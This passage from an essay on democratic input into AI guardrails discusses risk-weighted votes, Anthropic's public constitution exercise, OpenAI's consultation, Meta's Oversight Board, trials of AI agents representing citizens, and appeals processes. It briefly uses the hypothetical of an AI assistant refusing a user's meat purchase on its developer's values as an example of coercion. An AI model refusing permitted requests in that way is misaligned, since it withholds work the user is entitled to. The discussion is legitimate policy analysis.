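Weighting by exposure to risk can change the result far more. Suppose an AI system controls a dam that supplies electricity to a city of 1 million people, and 100,000 others live in the valley below. Each year, the dam exposes each person in the valley to a 1 in 10,000 risk of drowning, and each person in the city to a 1 in 10 million risk. The valley has 9% of the votes by headcount, but 99% if votes are proportional to risk, because 10 of the 10.1 expected deaths would happen there. The city would then have almost no say, although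 it would suffer blackouts if a very cautious guardrail kept shutting down the turbines.

Unequal votes follow quite naturally from the all-affected principle, though they sound undemocratic. If having interests at stake gives people a say, having more at stake might give them a larger one. Torbjörn Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* finds that influence in proportion to stakes fits best with the idea that democracy is a way of adding up interests. But as with the populations on the cable's route, somebody has to measure the stakes first, and they are much harder to measure when the harm is an insult to a prophet than when it is drowning.

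### Anthropic and OpenAI consult the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested whether the public could write rules for a language model. They used constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

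Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

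Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. For each statement, the organisers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and kept statements that scored about 0.72 or higher. A statement that 90% of each group supported would score 0.81 and be kept, while one with unanimous support in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.70 and be dropped. This rule protects the smaller group from the larger one. It would be much harder to use worldwide, because with ten groups, even 90% support in every group gives a score of only 0.35.

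Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that the public's list had 75 principles and Anthropic's own had 58. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other might refuse. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles, so they couldn't show that the public's model behaved as the public had asked.

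The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a disability rights principle from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But Anthropic's current constitution relies mainly on the company's own reasoning. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) call this shift "troubling" because the 2023 version at least drew on outside sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

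In 2025 OpenAI asked more than a thousand people worldwide to rank alternative answers to value-laden requests, then compared their views with its Model Spec. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed parts of the document where the two differed, but rejected some proposals, including ones on personalised political content and erotica, because of the risks. The consultation therefore affected the rules for deployed models, but OpenAI chose the participants, wrote the questions and decided which proposals to accept. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that companies have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them. That slightly understates what OpenAI did, but no major developer has given the public a binding vote.

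### The Oversight Board as a precedent

Meta has more experience applying one standard worldwide. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, consists of lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians from many countries. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on the post unless doing so would break the law, but may reject its advice on general policy. The Board applies Meta's rules and international human-rights law.

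A user in the Netherlands posted a video on Facebook of a child meeting two people dressed as Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, a traditional character that white performers often play in blackface. Facebook removed it under a worldwide rule against blackface. In its 2021 decision, the Oversight Board accepted that many Dutch people took part in the tradition without racist intent, but a majority upheld the removal because the caricature harmed Black people. A minority found too little evidence that this particular post caused harm. Anyone applying a local standard would have had to choose between the Dutch people who enjoyed the custom and those who felt demeaned by it.

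The Board can also find a uniform rule too blunt. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous people. In 2024 the Board advised Meta to end the blanket ban, because the word has several meanings and the ban suppressed much ordinary speech and news reporting. Meta agreed to change the policy. American staff relying on a translation might have missed the problem, which Arabic speakers had complained about for years.

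*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) mentions Meta's Oversight Board among the institutions that might help set standards for AI. The precedent has serious limits, though. Users didn't elect the Board's members, and Meta funded it through a trust and chose the first co-chairs. In January 2025 Meta loosened its worldwide rules on hateful conduct without consulting the Board, which could only criticise the change afterwards. The Board also decides only a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of appeals. Deciding so few can work for posts, because one ruling can guide many similar decisions, but an AI guardrail might block millions of private requests that nobody else sees.

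### AI representatives

In a trial from November 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a way to consult far more people. They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety policy. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Each participant tried three methods. In one, they discussed the budget with four AI agents that played invented people. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the last, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself.

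Participants gave average satisfaction ratings of 7.6 out of 10 for speaking themselves, 6.9 for the AI representative and 6.1 for the single system. They rated the first two methods about equally fair. Most felt their AI had represented them accurately, though one complained that hers had been "steamrolled". Every other speaker in the discussions was an AI, so the trial doesn't show how people would rate a debate with fellow citizens. The trial didn't change any company's rules.

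The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions with AI agents alone. Agents moved the final budget closer to their clients' wishes when they spoke later, or when their clients told them to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents based on one Claude model had more influence than those based on four competitors' models. So even if everyone has one representative, people who can afford a better model or know how to instruct one could end up with more influence. In the human trial, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

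### Why should the public decide at all?

Moral experts might write a better harm standard than a thousand volunteers. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine what someone would have to show to justify preferring the volunteers. Like Gabriel, they start from the premise that reasonable people disagree about morality, but they also doubt whether moral questions have correct answers. Advocates of democracy hope that giving people a say in a rule can justify it even when nobody can prove it right.

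Some of their arguments are about results. People may know better than experts what is good for them, and experts may be biased against groups they don't belong to. Large groups can also be more accurate than small ones if Condorcet's theorem applies. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, and that experts could vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. The theorem also requires that there be a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that motivated the vote.

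They find an argument about coercion more promising. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developer thinks eating meat is wrong. The developer is imposing her values on the user. To turn this into a case for democracy, an advocate has to show that such refusals can coerce people, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts couldn't prevent or justify it another way.

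Each of these claims has problems. A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or walk to the butcher, isn't coerced. Keeping several differently designed AI systems on the market might therefore protect users even if no vote is held, though it wouldn't protect people like the borrower.

Experts might also justify their rules by a method for acting under moral uncertainty. One such method multiplies how choiceworthy an option is under each moral theory by the probability of that theory, adds the results, and selects the option with the highest total. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and evidence may be no better at correcting them than it was at correcting the two theories about the joke.

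Democratic procedures need a justification too. Equal votes and open discussion are moral ideas, and someone who thinks elders or clergy should decide can reasonably reject them. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, which is related to the boundary problem. They add that if everyone has to agree, the resulting rules may be too thin to regulate an AI system, and that thicker rules again impose values on somebody. They conclude that mixing expert judgment with public input, with safeguards against AI monopolies, may work best.

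### Mistakes, appeals and revision

Majorities can be wrong. Visitors to the Moral Machine preferred to save executives over homeless people, and a vote among them could have put that preference into H. Experts have also endorsed terrible things, so the risk of error is a reason to limit what either group can decide. Beltoft and colleagues, who propose a method for writing constitutions for national AI models, would treat commitments grounded in human rights as relatively fixed and leave the rest open to revision.

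The drafters would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is contested if people still disagree about it after informed discussion, the disagreement follows social group lines, and evidence couldn't resolve it. The document then records the minority's wording beside the majority's, and a committee reviews both on a fixed schedule. The record will show if the same group keeps losing. A provision is underdetermined if the drafters deliberately leave it for later, for example because countries' laws conflict. In the meantime, the guardrail still has to allow or block each action, though it could pass some contested cases to a person.

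Participants may also lack information. The usual remedy is to give them briefings and time for discussion. Anthropic's exercise mostly lacked these, and people voted on an average of 34 short statements. In Anthis and colleagues' trial, discussion led people who spoke for themselves to move about 15% of their budgets to different priorities, though it is hard to say whether the new budgets were wiser. The researchers suggest that AI representatives could study confidential information that companies can't share with the public. That might improve the decisions, but the people represented would have trouble checking whether their agents had understood the information.

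The hardest objection to answer is that the company keeps the final decision. Beltoft and colleagues use a scale by the planner Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 classed consultation as tokenism when the people in power have no duty to act on what they hear. By that measure, Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises were tokenism, though they produced useful information. Beltoft and colleagues would let citizens propose and challenge provisions, and give the final decision to a committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens.

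They tested this committee in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and 50 seats, half of them for developers. The committee kept harmful provisions to at most a tenth of the document in nearly every run, even when 55% of the citizens were trying to insert them. But the simulation assumed that every developer was honest. When developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer and at least three-quarters of the citizens were malicious, the typical document contained almost nothing but harmful provisions. The safety of the process therefore depended largely on the developers, whose power it was meant to check. The simulation also labeled each provision as harmful or harmless in advance, so it couldn't test what happens when honest people disagree about which provisions are harmful.

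Appeals are a more modest check. Dobbe and colleagues, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, treat dissent as feedback that shows when a democracy's rules need changing, and they want developers to build channels for it. For a guardrail, this would mean telling users when it has blocked something and why, letting an independent body overrule the company, and hearing complaints about actions the guardrail allowed. The borrower could then object to the message to her brother even though nobody had consulted her.

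An appeals process also makes the boundary problem less pressing. The organisers of a vote have to list everyone with a claim in advance, but an appeals body can hear from people they overlooked and order a revision. It still needs a rule about who may complain, but the rule can be generous because a complaint doesn't decide anything by itself. Appeals work best for harms that are limited and reversible, however. People who might catch an infection from an AI-run laboratory, for example, need a say before it opens.
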